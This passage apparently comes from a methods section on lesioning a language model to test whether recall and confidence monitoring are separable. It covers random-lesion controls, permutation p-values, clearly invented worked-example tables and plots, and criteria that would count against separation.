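Each lesion must stay in place both while the model answers and while the researchers measure its confidence, because a lesion applied only after the answer could not affect accuracy. Recall and checking might use the same layers at different tokens, so the search can include lesions at particular tokens, such as the name in the question or the end of the answer.

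The researchers apply each lesion at several strengths. They can move activations gradually towards their average instead of setting them to zero, and record when the activations leave their natural range. They also apply both lesions together, which is easy in a model and almost never possible in patients.

For comparison, they make about 1,000 random lesions of the same size. These should come from the same layers and tokens as the chosen ones, and some should be strong enough to do equal overall damage. Shuffled changes of the kind that Kousar and Zia used provide a further check. The chance of a random lesion being as selective as the chosen one is then approximately

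p = (1 + number of random lesions at least as selective) / (1 + number of random lesions)

If 4 of 999 random lesions are at least as selective, p is 0.005.

A statistically insignificant change is not enough to call an ability "spared", because a small study would find almost everything spared. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would ignore, say 0.05 in AUROC, and show that the real loss is smaller. Finally, they should repeat the procedure in models of different families and sizes. Larger models may need larger lesions. Roll's group detected no symptoms from single-layer lesions in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the contrast between attention and feedforward damage returned when they damaged several layers at once.

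### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. In the first case, one process supports both recall and monitoring, and the lesions differ only in how much of it they leave intact.

| One shared process | Process left | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (N) | 100% | 60% | 0.85 |
| Lesion M, half strength (m) | 80% | 59% | 0.75 |
| Lesion M, full strength (M) | 60% | 56% | 0.66 |
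| Lesion K, half strength (k) | 40% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Both at half strength (x) | 32% | 39% | 0.61 |
| Lesion K, full strength (K) | 20% | 30% | 0.60 |

Lesion K leaves the model worse than Lesion M on both measures, so the results lack the cross-over needed for a double dissociation. They could easily be mistaken for one because of how the losses are distributed. Compared with the intact model, Lesion M lowers AUROC by 0.19 and accuracy by only 4 points. Compared with Lesion M, Lesion K lowers accuracy by a further 26 points and AUROC by only 0.06.

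In the second case, recall and monitoring depend on two processes, and each lesion mainly damages one of them.

| Two processes | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (N) | 60% | 0.85 |
| Lesion M, half strength (m) | 59% | 0.70 |
| Lesion M, full strength (M) | 57% | 0.56 |
| Lesion K, half strength (k) | 46% | 0.84 |
| Both at half strength (x) | 45% | 0.69 |
| Lesion K, full strength (K) | 30% | 0.81 |

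Now accuracy is much lower after Lesion K, and AUROC is much lower after Lesion M. The plots show both cases, with AUROC rounded to the nearest 0.05.

```
One shared process

AUROC
0.85 |                               N
0.80 |
0.75 |                              m
0.70 |
0.65 |                           M
0.60 | K        x     k
0.55 |
     +----------------------------------
       30        40        50        60
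       Forced-choice accuracy (%)

Two processes

AUROC
0.85 |                 k             N
0.80 | K
0.75 |
0.70 |                x             m
0.65 |
0.60 |
0.55 |                            M
     +----------------------------------
       30        40        50        60
       Forced-choice accuracy (%)
```

In the first plot, a single curve that never falls passes through every point. No such curve fits the second plot, because accuracy rises from K to M while AUROC falls. A curve that never rises doesn't fit either, because both scores fall from N to x. With real data, researchers would find the best-fitting curve that either never falls or never rises, simulate many experiments in which that curve is true, and count how often chance produces a misfit as large as the one they observed.

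The fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.81 after Lesion K is nearly three times its standard error with 2,000 questions, but less than one standard error with 200. The combined lesion helps because it lowers both scores substantially, so the one-curve test doesn't have to rely on that small fall.

Combining the lesions also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. In the two-process case, half of Lesion K lowers accuracy by 14 points with or without half of Lesion M. In the shared case, it lowers accuracy by 15 points alone and by 20 after half of Lesion M, because both lesions use up the same reserve. This evidence is weaker than the one-curve test, since whether two losses simply add up depends on the scale used to measure them.

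### Results that would count against separation

The clearest evidence against separation would be a curve that predicts AUROC from accuracy alone after new lesions. Researchers could fit the curve to half of the lesions and test it on the other half, including lesions chosen to break the pattern. If its predictions matched the measured AUROC as closely as repeated measurements of the same lesion match each other, assuming two processes would explain nothing more than assuming one. This test would be fairer than the comparison with average confidence in SCIURus because it uses AUROC.

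A single curve would be little evidence of a shared process if the test could not have detected a separate monitor. Researchers can check this by adding a monitor to a copy of the model. They could train a small module to predict from the model's activations whether each answer is right, and use its output as the measure of confidence. Damaging the module should lower AUROC without changing any answers. If the search fails to find this known monitor among the other parts, its failure to find one in the original model is not evidence of a shared process.

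Other results would mean that a lesion is no longer evidence that recall and monitoring are separate processes, though they could still be separate. The lesion might lose its selectivity on new questions, or random lesions might be just as selective. The effect might also appear only when activations are outside their natural range, or only with one measure of confidence.
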